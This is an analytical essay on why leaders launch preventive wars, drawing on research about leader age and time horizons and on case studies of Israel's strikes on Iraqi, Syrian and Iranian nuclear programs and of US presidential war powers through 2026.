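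In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Horowitz, Stam and Ellis combined leaders' experiences into scores that estimate how likely each leader is to take military risks. *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a War on the Rocks review of the book, says it "should have been unnecessary" because everyone already knows that Hitler made a difference that another German leader might not have. But knowing that Hitler mattered doesn't help anyone identify which new leaders to worry about. A score at least provides a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. The most demanding test is to compare its predictions with the behavior of leaders whose records were not used to construct it.

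### Why studies of age disagree

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 observations of pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate militarized disputes. Age made the most difference in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, the risk of conflict fell as leaders grew older, relative to other regimes. Young dictators may be more dangerous because many of them have just taken power by force.

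In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about democracies. They suspected that voters expecting trouble abroad might prefer older leaders, which would make older leaders look more warlike than they are.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 elections in dangerous times and 100 in calm times. Voters choose the older candidate in 80 of the dangerous elections but only 20 of the calm ones. In dangerous times, 30 percent of older leaders and 40 percent of younger ones get into a dispute. In calm times, the figures are 5 and 10 percent. Older leaders are more peaceful in both situations, but they have

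80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.05 = 25

disputes per 100 leaders, and younger leaders have only

20 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.10 = 16.

A researcher who ignored the circumstances of the elections would conclude that age makes leaders more aggressive.

To avoid this problem, Bertoli and colleagues studied very close elections between candidates of very different ages. Who wins such an election is almost a matter of luck, so countries that narrowly elected the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elected the younger one. The countries that chose the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The estimated difference was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature, as one would expect if leaders' traits matter more when leaders have more freedom to act.

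For democracies, this is stronger evidence than the 2005 result because it directly addresses how countries select their leaders. But a close election only makes it nearly random which candidate wins. The older candidate may also have more experience in government or belong to a more cautious party, so the design measures the effect of electing the older candidate, which may not be the effect of age alone. It also can't be used for dictators, and it counts all military conflicts, not just preventive wars.

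The article's introduction mentions Franz Joseph of Austria, who broke with Russia during the Crimean War at 23, against the advice of the 80-year-old Metternich. But he made another dangerous decision at 83, when he declared war on Serbia in July 1914 after his advisers had argued that Austria-Hungary's position would only get worse.

### From averages to one leader

These averages are hard to apply to individuals, as Kennedy and Johnson show. Kennedy was 46 in the autumn of 1963 and had commanded a torpedo boat in combat. Johnson was 56 a year later. He had been a naval reserve officer, but his only exposure to combat was as an observer on one bomber flight. The 2005 study and the findings on military service both suggest that Johnson was more likely to use force, while the study of close elections suggests that Kennedy was. Kennedy was more interested in attacking China's nuclear sites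 than Johnson was, but Johnson sent large American ground forces to Vietnam.

If preventive wars are rare, even a trait that greatly increases the risk of war may not help much in predicting what a particular leader will do. Suppose 1 percent of leaders who face a rising rival start a preventive war, and a certain background triples the risk. Then 97 of every 100 leaders with this background will still not start one. The background could help forecast wars across many countries and years, but a government trying to predict one rival's next decision would learn more from what the rival's leader has said and done about the specific threat.

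### Time horizons and term limits

David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) examines why established powers often cooperate with rising states that may later threaten them. Cooperation brings benefits now, such as trade or help against another rival, while the danger is distant and uncertain. Leaders with short time horizons therefore tend to put off confrontation.

The two-period example shows how strong this effect can be. Let w be the weight a leader gives to the second period, and assume that the costs of war all fall in the first. If he feels the full cost of 15, war is worth

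75 + 75w − 15

to him, and peace is worth

100 + 40w.

If he gives the second period half weight, war is worth 97.5 and peace 120. Even the leader who feels only 5 of the costs then prefers peace, and he does so at any weight below about 0.86. In the version with a steeper decline, where the country would gain from attacking, a leader who feels all the costs attacks only if w, the weight he gives the second period, exceeds 40/45, or about 0.89. A short time horizon can therefore prevent both wars that serve only the leader and wars that would benefit his country.

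In *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Philip Streich and Levy question the assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate. Psychological experiments suggest that people discount heavily between now and the near future, but much less between two distant dates. This could lead a leader to keep postponing a war he had planned. Suppose he gives anything after this year 70 percent of its full value, whether it happens next year or later. An attack would cost 10 when it took place and bring a benefit of 12 one year afterward. If he plans the attack for next year, it is worth

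0.7 × 12 − 0.7 × 10 = 1.4,

so he intends to go ahead. When next year comes, the cost is immediate, and the attack is worth

0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6.

The leader puts off the attack again. A rival that hears about the plans may take them seriously and arm faster, even though the attack never comes.

*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2014), a study of 48 democracies with term limits, found that leaders who could not run again were more likely to start militarized disputes than those who could. If short time horizons were all that mattered, leaders in their final term should have been especially cautious.

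The likely reason is that a term limit also frees a leader from punishment by the voters. Suppose this reduces the costs he feels in the example from 15 to 5. If he still gives the second period full weight, he now attacks. But if the approaching end of his term also reduces that weight to 0.8, war is worth 130 and peace 132, so he does not. The effect of a term limit on preventive war depends on which change is larger. The finding about disputes doesn't show which is larger, because a leader can win many disputes while still in office, whereas most benefits of a preventive war come later.

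### Legacy and distrust of a successor

A leader near the end of his career may care more about the future than about the time he has left. Eisenhower, the first president whom the Constitution barred from a third term, wrote in 1953 about what the government owed to future generations. A leader who wants history to remember him for removing a threat may give the second period more weight than the first. In the original example, a leader who feels all the costs attacks once w exceeds 40/35, or about 1.14. At a weight of 1.2, war is worth 150 to him and peace 148. He would sacrifice the present generation for a later one, although the country would be better off at peace if it valued both equally.

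Distrust of a successor can have the same effect even if the leader has no unusual concern for the future. Peace is worth 140 only if whoever governs in the second period obtains 40 from the stronger rival. A leader who expects his successor to settle for less than 35 will attack now, because peace is then worth less than the 135 he expects from war. If he thinks his successor will concede everything, he will attack even if he weights the second period at only 0.54.

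Hitler feared Germany's decline and had a low opinion of any possible successor. In November 1937, he told his military chiefs that Germany would have to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, because other countries' rearmament would then be eroding its advantage. He asked them to treat his remarks as his testament if he died. In August 1939, he told his commanders that probably no future German leader would have his authority, and that an assassin could remove him at any time. The next day, he told the British ambassador that he was 50 and would rather have a war now than at 55 or 60. He was trying to persuade his commanders and frighten the British, so he may have exaggerated. He wanted conquest whatever the balance of power, and his fear of running out of time mainly affected when he went to war.

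Old age can therefore make a leader care less about a distant threat or make him more anxious to deal with it himself. A theory that allows both can explain any decision after the fact. Researchers can make it testable by examining, before the decision, how a leader is preparing for his departure. A leader who has chosen a successor he trusts, or negotiated limits on the rival that will hold after he leaves, has less reason to fight before then than one who believes nobody else will act.

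## Israel's attacks on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear programs

In early 1981 Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister from 1977 to 1983, seemed likely to lose an election to Shimon Peres. Begin doubted that Peres would ever attack the nuclear reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, three weeks before the vote.

Since then, Israeli governments have attacked a nuclear site in Syria, considered attacking Iran but decided against it, and later gone to war with Iran twice. To start a war, an Israeli prime minister needs the approval of the cabinet, or of the smaller security cabinet acting for it. Because Israeli governments are coalitions, some of these ministers lead other parties.

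### Osirak, 1981

France had sold Iraq the Osirak reactor for peaceful use under international inspection. Begin believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs. According to Begin Center Diary's *Reviewing Begin's Decision to Bomb Iraq's Nuclear Facility* (2013), Begin had lost both parents in the Holocaust and had nightmares about Jewish children dying in a second one. He made most of his statements about the reactor after the raid, when he had to defend his decision, so the earlier record is more informative. His cabinet approved an attack in principle by 10 votes to 6 in October 1980, before the election date was set.

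The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* lists the Israelis who objected to the raid, including Deputy Prime Minister Yigal Yadin, the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service), and former defense ministers Ezer Weizman and Peres. They doubted that the raid would succeed and expected it to anger the United States.

Begin first planned the raid for May 10 but postponed it after Peres found out and urged him in a letter to drop it. France elected a new president on May 10, and Peres hoped the new president would limit French help to Iraq, but on May 26 the new French foreign minister said France would honor its contracts. Begin also believed that bombing the reactor after it started operating, perhaps that summer, would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. He faced two deadlines within a few months of each other, the reactor's start-up and Israel's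 election.

The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin had not consulted Washington. According to Mosaic's *The Lessons of Israel's Destruction of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019), the Reagan administration held back four F-16s and supported a United Nations resolution condemning the attack. Israel announced the raid the next day, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Is the 'Begin Doctrine' still relevant for Israel against Iran?*, Begin held a press conference the day after that.

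Begin's Likud won 48 seats on June 30, and Peres's Labor alignment won 47. Labor had led by a wide margin at the start of the year, but tax cuts had helped Likud close much of the gap before the raid. Nobody can say how many votes the raid added, but with a one-seat margin even a small effect could have mattered.

The Osirak raid also set a precedent. *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin 2018) describes Israel's unofficial policy of keeping countries that call for its destruction from acquiring nuclear weapons. Amos Yadlin flew one of the aircraft in the raid and headed military intelligence when Israel applied the policy to Syria.

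### Al-Kibar, 2007

In the summer of 2006, Yadlin's analysts noticed an isolated building near the Syrian city of Deir ez-Zor. Middle East Forum's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* reports that they suspected it was a reactor partly because Syria was secretly cooperating with North Korea. In March 2007, Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside the building, known as al-Kibar, that confirmed the suspicion. Because Syria had hidden the reactor from inspectors, this was much firmer evidence of Syria's intentions than Israel had of Iraq's in 1981.

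Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) reports that Vice President Dick Cheney favored a strike, but the national security adviser and the secretaries of state and defense opposed one. Bush refused. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) quotes his explanation that the air force could have destroyed the target easily, but bombing a country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". According to Mosaic, Bush also expected Israel to hold back, yet he did not reprimand Olmert afterward and offered support if Syria retaliated.

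Olmert was politically weak. His approval had collapsed after Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, an official inquiry had criticized him severely, and he was under investigation for corruption. His defense minister, Ehud Barak, wanted more time. Olmert later accused Barak of waiting for the inquiry's final report to force Olmert from office, while Barak said the military plans weren't ready. On September 5, the security cabinet approved the attack with one abstention, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that night.

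Olmert said nothing in public, hoping that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel forced to retaliate if Israel did not humiliate him. Assad didn't retaliate, and Syria bulldozed the site. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, nearly spoiled the plan two weeks after the raid when he said on television that he had known about the operation from the start and supported it. Israel admitted the raid only in March 2018. Foreign newspapers had linked it to Israel within weeks, so voters knew something about it, but Olmert couldn't campaign on it. He announced his resignation in 2008 because of the corruption investigations.

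### The attack on Iran that Israel did not carry out, 2010–12

Netanyahu became prime minister again in 2009, with Barak as his defense minister. Both feared that Iran would soon move its uranium enrichment to a site under a mountain at Fordow, where Israeli bombs could not reach it. This was a typical preventive motive, because Israel was about to lose the option of an effective strike.

In 2010 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defense Minister Ehud Barak told the army and the Mossad to prepare for a strike at short notice. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, warned that the preparations might themselves start a war. The head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, argued that only the cabinet could make such a decision. After retiring in 2011, Dagan publicly called an air attack on Iran the stupidest idea he had ever heard. Barak later blamed Ashkenazi for not having the army ready. He also said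 that in 2011, when a new chief of staff judged a strike possible, two senior ministers changed their minds. American opposition was the obstacle in 2012.

The dispute continued after these officials left. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Netanyahu vs. the Generals* quotes Yaakov Peri, a former security chief who had served in one of Netanyahu's cabinets. Peri thought it was an exaggeration to call the security establishment Israel's real opposition, but he named Iran as one of the two issues on which it disagreed with the prime minister.

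Some Israelis believe Netanyahu and Barak were bluffing to make other governments impose harsher sanctions on Iran. If so, the security chiefs' opposition did not prevent an attack, because the two leaders were never going to order one. But Dagan and Ashkenazi took the danger of an attack seriously enough to resist a direct instruction.

Netanyahu had a large coalition and no strong rival in these years, so he had little need to use a war as a distraction. Israeli officers' resistance to attacking Iran fits the finding from the United States that officers are often more cautious than civilians about starting wars. The Israeli officers expected Iran's ally Hezbollah to fire thousands of rockets from Lebanon, and they thought sabotage could delay the Iranian program with much less harm to Israel.

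### The wars of 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran was closer to a bomb and less able to defend itself. International inspectors estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from weapons grade. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses in 2024. These defenses would recover in time, so Israel's advantage was temporary, much like Iraq's over Iran in 1980.

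American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Netanyahu said it could build several within a short time. Both claims could be true, since the first is about Iran's intentions and the second about its capacity, but only a leader who expects the worst of Iran would treat capacity alone as a reason for war. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Berenji, 2025) traces Israel's decision to attack back to the Begin Doctrine.

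The heads of the army and the Mossad now supported an attack, and the security cabinet approved it on June 12. The bombing began early the next morning. The opposition leader, Yair Lapid, backed the war. In polls that week, about four in five Jewish Israelis also supported it, but few Arab Israelis did. American aircraft joined on June 22 and hit Fordow with bombs that Israel did not have. A ceasefire followed two days later.

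When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Netanyahu was on trial for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, and prosecutors had begun cross-examining him that month. Ultra-Orthodox parties in his coalition were also threatening to bring down the government over military conscription. The immediate danger to the coalition passed a day before the attack, when parliament voted 61 to 53 on the night of June 11–12 to reject a bill to dissolve itself. Likud gained a few seats in polls after the war, but the coalition still fell short of a majority.

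Middle East Forum's *Iran Strike Scenarios* (2026) cites a Pentagon estimate that the strikes set Iran's nuclear program back about two years. In February 2026, satellite pictures showed Iran repairing missile bases and rebuilding deeper underground, where American bombs might not reach. Middle East Forum concludes that Israel and the United States attacked before they lost their advantage. It is an advocacy organization that supported the war, and it published this assessment on the war's first day.

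The joint attack began on February 28. An Israeli defense official told Reuters that planning had taken months and that the allies had set the date weeks earlier, so they probably chose it while the United States was still negotiating with Iran. The United States demanded that Iran give up enrichment on its own soil, and Iran refused.

Begin and Olmert had each sent aircraft against a single building, but the first wave of attacks on Iran in 2026 hit the supreme leader's compound, several ministries and the headquarters of the atomic agency. Such a campaign can still have a preventive motive, because a new regime might make promises that the old one could not credibly make. But it was also attractive for other reasons, since Iran's government had just killed thousands of protesters and its enemies could hope that it would fall.

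### The election of October 2026

Israeli law required an election by October 27, 2026, and the government lasted until that day. On election night, Netanyahu told supporters that Israel had killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and that Iran was "weaker than ever". He credited Israel's soldiers and "the decisions we made" (Levinsohn, 2026, *Netanyahu vows to confront Iran threat alongside Trump*).

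Netanyahu still lost his majority. Likud remained the largest party with 27 of the 120 seats, but his bloc won only 53, according to Business Today's *Netanyahu out?* (2026). The opposition bloc, led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, won 48, and two Arab-led lists won 19. Netanyahu's bloc had held 68 seats at its peak in the previous parliament, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026).

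The result can't show how the wars affected Netanyahu's support, because voters were also judging the war in Gaza, the exemption of ultra-Orthodox men from military service and the government's failure to prevent the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. He lost his majority, but he might have done worse without the wars, since the opposition did less well than pre-election polls had predicted. Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid (2026), in *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews*, point to his lead among Jewish voters. His bloc won 53 of the 101 seats that did not go to Arab-led lists.

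President Isaac Herzog then asked each party whom it wanted as prime minister. Eisenkot received 67 recommendations, 48 from his own bloc and 19 from the Arab-led lists. Netanyahu received 46, because an ultra-Orthodox party in his bloc with seven seats recommended nobody. On November 8, Herzog asked Eisenkot to form a government, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *President Herzog tasks Gadi Eisenkot with forming Israel’s next government* (2026).

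Eisenkot had 28 days to form a government, which Herzog could extend by 14. Talks on a unity government with Likud stalled, and each side accused the other of bad faith, according to The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot vows to form government within 8 days*. Then Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister in Eisenkot's bloc, refused to support a government that depended on the larger Arab-led list. *Build your own coalition* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that on December 3 the six other lawmakers from Bennett's party broke with him and opened their own negotiations. That evening Eisenkot was close to a deal but had not yet presented a government. Netanyahu remained in office as caretaker.

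### Preventive or diversionary?

| Decision | Prime minister's position | Publicity | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Iraq, 1981 | Election in three weeks | Announced the next day | Likud finished one seat ahead |
| Attack on Syria, 2007 | Very unpopular, under investigation | No admission until 2018 | Olmert announced his resignation in 2008 |
| No attack on Iran, 2010–12 | Secure | Open public debate | Netanyahu won the 2013 election |
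| Attack on Iran, June 2025 | On trial, with a shaky coalition | Immediate | Small gain in polls |
| Attack on Iran, February 2026 | On trial, with an election within eight months | Immediate | Lost majority in October |

All four attacks took place under prime ministers in political trouble, and the one who was secure did not attack. This looks like diversion, but trouble is normal for Israeli prime ministers. If, for illustration, they are insecure 80 percent of the time, the probability that four unrelated attacks would all fall in insecure periods is

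0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The one exception is also weak support for the diversion theory, because Netanyahu apparently wanted to attack Iran in 2010–12, before he had a trial to distract from, and others stopped him.

The al-Kibar raid is the clearest evidence against the idea that leaders attack to divert attention from domestic problems. Olmert needed a success more than any of the other leaders, yet he gave up the chance to claim one because he thought silence would prevent a war. Netanyahu, the politician most likely to benefit from Olmert's fall, also supported the raid.

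The role of domestic politics in the Osirak raid is harder to judge. The cabinet vote of October 1980 shows that Begin already wanted to destroy the reactor before he had an election to win. But his intelligence chiefs and his main rival, Shimon Peres, opposed the raid, and the election probably affected its timing. Begin may have hoped the raid would win him votes, but he also feared that Peres would let Iraq finish the reactor, which gave him a preventive reason to strike before the election.

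Israel's military and most of Netanyahu's rivals supported the 2025 war with Iran. Politicians tend to rally behind a government once a war has begun, so their earlier positions are better evidence of what they would have done in office. In October 2024, while preparing to run against Netanyahu, Bennett called for an attack on Iran's nuclear sites. Another prime minister might therefore have made the same decision. Netanyahu's troubles could still have influenced the timing, but so could Iran's growing stock of uranium and its damaged defenses.

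The best evidence of a domestic motive concerns a third attack, which Netanyahu has been pressing President Trump to support since the election. It had not taken place by December 3. The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires* reports that Eisenkot, who shares much of Netanyahu's outlook on security and regards Iran as a threat, sees no urgency. He fears that a war would let Netanyahu delay the formation of a new government, perhaps until another election. For the first time since 1981, an Israeli prime minister's leading rival opposes an attack that the prime minister wants. 1news.az's *Netanyahu and Eisenkot each vow to form government after Israeli election* (2026) points out that Netanyahu could also go to prison if he loses power. He therefore has more to fear than an ordinary election defeat, like the leaders facing coups in Chiozza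 and Goemans's research. But Eisenkot isn't neutral either, since he would lose his chance to govern if war broke out.

These decisions also fit the narrower claim that democracies attack preventively only when they expect the target's response to be bearable. Iraq was at war with Iran when Israel attacked Iraq in 1981, and Israel waited until Hezbollah was weak before attacking Iran. The decisions do not support the idea that democratic voters reject preventive attacks on principle.

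### Did the Osirak raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

In June 1981, Israeli voters could judge the Osirak raid only as a military operation. Its effect on Iraq's nuclear program became clearer after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons effort.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. It concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons program, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. According to a summary of her account in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's earlier nuclear program lacked direction, the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and inspectors could probably have detected an attempt to misuse it.

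Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would eventually have wanted a bomb anyway, and that the raid removed his easiest route to one. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, because she finds that Iraq had to switch to a slower and more difficult method.

The raid therefore made Iraq more determined but less capable. Suppose that without it there was a 30 percent chance that Iraq would try to build a bomb, and that an attempt would have had an 80 percent chance of success within ten years. The chance of an Iraqi bomb was then

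0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

If Iraq was certain to try to build a bomb after the raid, the raid helped only if the harder route had less than a 24 percent chance of success. Iraq's progress by 1991 suggests the chance was not small. But nobody knows whether Saddam would have let the program drift through eight years of war with Iran had the raid not happened, so the 24 percent threshold is as uncertain as the harder route's chance of success.

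The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes more broadly that a strike may halt a program temporarily but can also drive it underground and create a false sense of security. Syria, however, never rebuilt its reactor, and civil war broke out there less than four years after the raid.

### How Israel compares with other attackers

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past conflict is 2.8 times its standard error, which would rarely happen if past conflict had no effect.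 Other researchers have reproduced this figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the judgments about what counted as serious consideration.

In a working version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers, though individual cases can differ. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared condemnation.

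This finding concerns the target's regime type. Both democracies (Britain, the United States and Israel) and non-democracies (Iraq and revolutionary Iran) have bombed nuclear sites. Every target that did not yet have nuclear weapons was a non-democracy. This may be partly because democracies that sought the bomb, such as Britain and France, were allies of the states best able to stop them. Autocracies have also considered attacking democracies, as Egypt did when it planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967.

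The Syrian and Iranian cases fall outside the data but fit the pattern. Israel's restraint toward Algeria also fits, since Algeria's nuclear program worried some governments but the country had never fought a major war with Israel. However, past conflict and autocracy change too slowly to explain why Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and not in 2011.

Israel's record is a poor guide to what other democracies would do, for several reasons. Israel is small, its targets had fought it or called for its destruction, and many of its citizens see a nuclear-armed enemy as a threat of extermination. It is also widely believed to have nuclear weapons, which limits how far an enemy can escalate. The Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programs each depended on one vulnerable building, so a single raid could do most of the damage.

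The five decisions aren't independent tests either, because one country with an established doctrine made them all, and Netanyahu made three of them. It is unclear how many were decisions for war. The attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar were raids. Iran's government reported just over 1,000 deaths in June 2025, but these included several hundred civilians, so even that conflict may fall short of Schweller's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths for a war.

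Israel's dependence on the United States has also grown. Begin attacked without asking Washington, and Olmert attacked after Washington refused to do so itself. Netanyahu needed American bombers to attack Fordow, and in 2026 he went to war jointly with the United States. In early December, he was still waiting for Trump to approve his proposal for a third attack. Trump's party had just suffered sharp losses in the midterm elections.

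## The American president's power to order a preventive attack, and the checks on it

Unlike an Israeli prime minister, an American president does not need a cabinet vote to start a war, because his cabinet only advises him. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress last used it in 1942. Presidents have since ordered many attacks without asking Congress, including both attacks on Iran.

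### Congress and the War Powers Resolution

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, delegates changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" it, so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. On this reading, the president would always need Congress's approval for a preventive attack, because there is no attack to repel. Presidents of both parties have claimed much broader power since 1950, when Truman sent troops to Korea without a vote.

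Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it or extends the deadline, but can take another 30 days if needed to withdraw the troops safely.

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed to restrain presidents, opens by naming only three situations in which a president may send forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific law, or an attack on the United States or its forces. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) treats this list as binding, which would rule out any preventive attack without Congress's approval. The government's lawyers say the list is only a statement of policy.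 They also argue that the resolution's requirement of a report within 48 hours, followed by a 60-day limit, makes sense only if the president may start hostilities on his own.

The law also allowed Congress to end an operation by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change anyone's legal rights or duties without giving the president a chance to veto the measure. Most lawyers therefore conclude that a concurrent resolution cannot force a president to stop fighting. Some Democrats disagree because no court has applied the ruling to war powers. Their view is arguable because *Chadha* concerned a power that Congress had delegated to the executive, and Congress never delegated its power to declare war.

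The alternative is a joint resolution, which becomes law if the president signs it or if two thirds of each chamber override his veto. Congress passed one in 2019 against American involvement in Yemen's war and another in 2020 against hostilities with Iran. Trump vetoed both, and the Senate failed to override him.

The veto favors a president who attacks before asking Congress. He needs a majority in both chambers to get a war approved, but if he has already started it, he can veto a resolution to end it and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. In selectorate theory's terms, he needs a smaller coalition in Congress once he has attacked.

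### The Justice Department's test

Courts have mostly avoided disputes over war powers, so presidents rely on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for legal advice. Its best-known opinion on the subject concerns the air strikes President Obama ordered in 2011 to protect Libyan civilians from their government.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) applies two tests: whether an operation serves an important national interest, and whether its expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense. It identifies two interests in Libya, regional stability and the credibility of the United Nations Security Council, which had authorized force. Under the second test, only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" would generally count as war, typically ones that put American troops at significant risk for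 a long time. The office had already decided in the 1990s that sending up to 20,000 troops to Haiti and about as many to Bosnia did not amount to war, and the Libya operation, an air campaign without ground troops, was well below that level.

In 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same test to air strikes on Syrian chemical weapons facilities. It accepted deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons as a national interest, and said the worth of such interests was "a question more of policy than of law". This brings the test close to covering preventive strikes, although Syria had already used its weapons.

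An Office of Legal Counsel opinion written before the Iraq war went further, concluding that if the president thought Iraq's development of weapons of mass destruction might endanger national security, he could use force to destroy them without asking Congress. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the office, quotes it in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*. He knows of no case in which the office used its test to tell a president that he could not use force, and he thinks the only real constraints are political. His evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the office publishes opinions on operations that took place, and a plan that a president dropped after his lawyers objected would probably leave no opinion.

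The office loosened the test again when American forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the office's opinion used American casualties in Vietnam and Iraq as reference points for what might count as war. By that standard, even the death of the entire team sent to capture Maduro would not have been enough to count. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, objects that the opinion looks almost entirely at the danger to American troops, while earlier opinions weighed many circumstances. According to Just Security, the opinion sets out the arguments but leaves the legal conclusion to the president.

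Under this test, a president can bomb a weak country without a vote in Congress, no matter how many of its people die, but would still need one for a long ground war against a strong country. The law therefore constrains presidents least when the target is weak, which is the kind of target democracies seem most willing to attack. It is strictest about wars that a president would hesitate to start anyway for fear of heavy losses.

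### Covert action and cyber operations

A president who wants to sabotage a rival's program without a public attack can order a covert action, in which the United States intends to hide its role. A 1991 law requires him to sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He normally reports the operation to the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees. They can object but cannot veto the operation, and secrecy rules keep them from objecting publicly.

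Military cyber operations are subject to even less advance scrutiny. In a 2018 defense law, Congress classified secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the rules for covert action. The secretary of defense must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. The 2018 law also authorizes the military to disrupt active cyberattack campaigns against the United States by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. It does not clearly cover sabotage of a program that is only a future threat, so a president would probably also have to rely on his constitutional powers.

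The best-known example of such sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. Eisenhower thought Congress could not approve a surprise attack because it could not vote in secret. Presidents can keep covert and cyber operations secret because the rules do not require Congress to vote on them.

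### The strikes of June 2025

American bombers hit Iran on June 22, 2025. In a letter to Congress the next day, Trump called the strikes "limited in scope and purpose" (Manes 2025, *White House Releases Letter Notifying Congress of Iran Strikes*). The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) justifies the strikes as collective self-defense of Israel and cites the president's constitutional powers as his authority.

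The strikes easily met the Justice Department's test because they took one night and killed no Americans. The Daily Signal's *Trump Didn’t Need Congressional Approval for Iran Strike* points out that Nancy Pelosi, then a leading House Democrat, had accepted Obama's claim that he could attack Libya without a vote. Goldsmith was less certain. In Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, he called the constitutional law of war powers "inscrutable".

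On June 27, the Senate rejected a resolution, 47 to 53, that would have required Congress's approval for further hostilities with Iran. The fighting had already stopped, so the resolution would have applied to any new attack.

### How the United States went to war in February 2026

The war that began on February 28, 2026, was far larger. Trump had moved forces to the region while his envoys negotiated with Iran. Anderson reports that Trump decided in the last week of February that the negotiations had reached an impasse, although the mediators said the talks were making progress. An Israeli official said that the allies had set the date of the attack weeks earlier. If that is right, the state of the talks cannot fully explain the decision to attack.

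The House and Senate had scheduled debates on resolutions requiring congressional approval for an attack on Iran, but Trump attacked before they could vote. He promised the war would last weeks. Kelanic (*A security dilemma made worse*, 2026) thinks the administration expected Iran's surviving leaders to give in or be replaced through a popular uprising. The easy success of June 2025 may have encouraged this optimism.

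Kelanic lists four reasons Trump gave for the war: Iran's nuclear program, its missiles and other conventional forces, its support for armed groups, and its killing of protesters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the clearest preventive reason. He said Iran would cross a "line of immunity" within a year or eighteen months, with so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

The official legal explanation was different. In his March 2 report to Congress, Trump said he was protecting American forces and territory, defending Israel and other allies, and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, the State Department added that the United States had acted partly at Israel's request, according to Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026).

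The government had a legal reason not to call the war preventive. The UN Charter permits self-defense against an armed attack, and most governments take this to include an imminent attack, but not a threat that may develop in a year. The war's defenders therefore had to show that Iran was about to attack or that a war was already under way.

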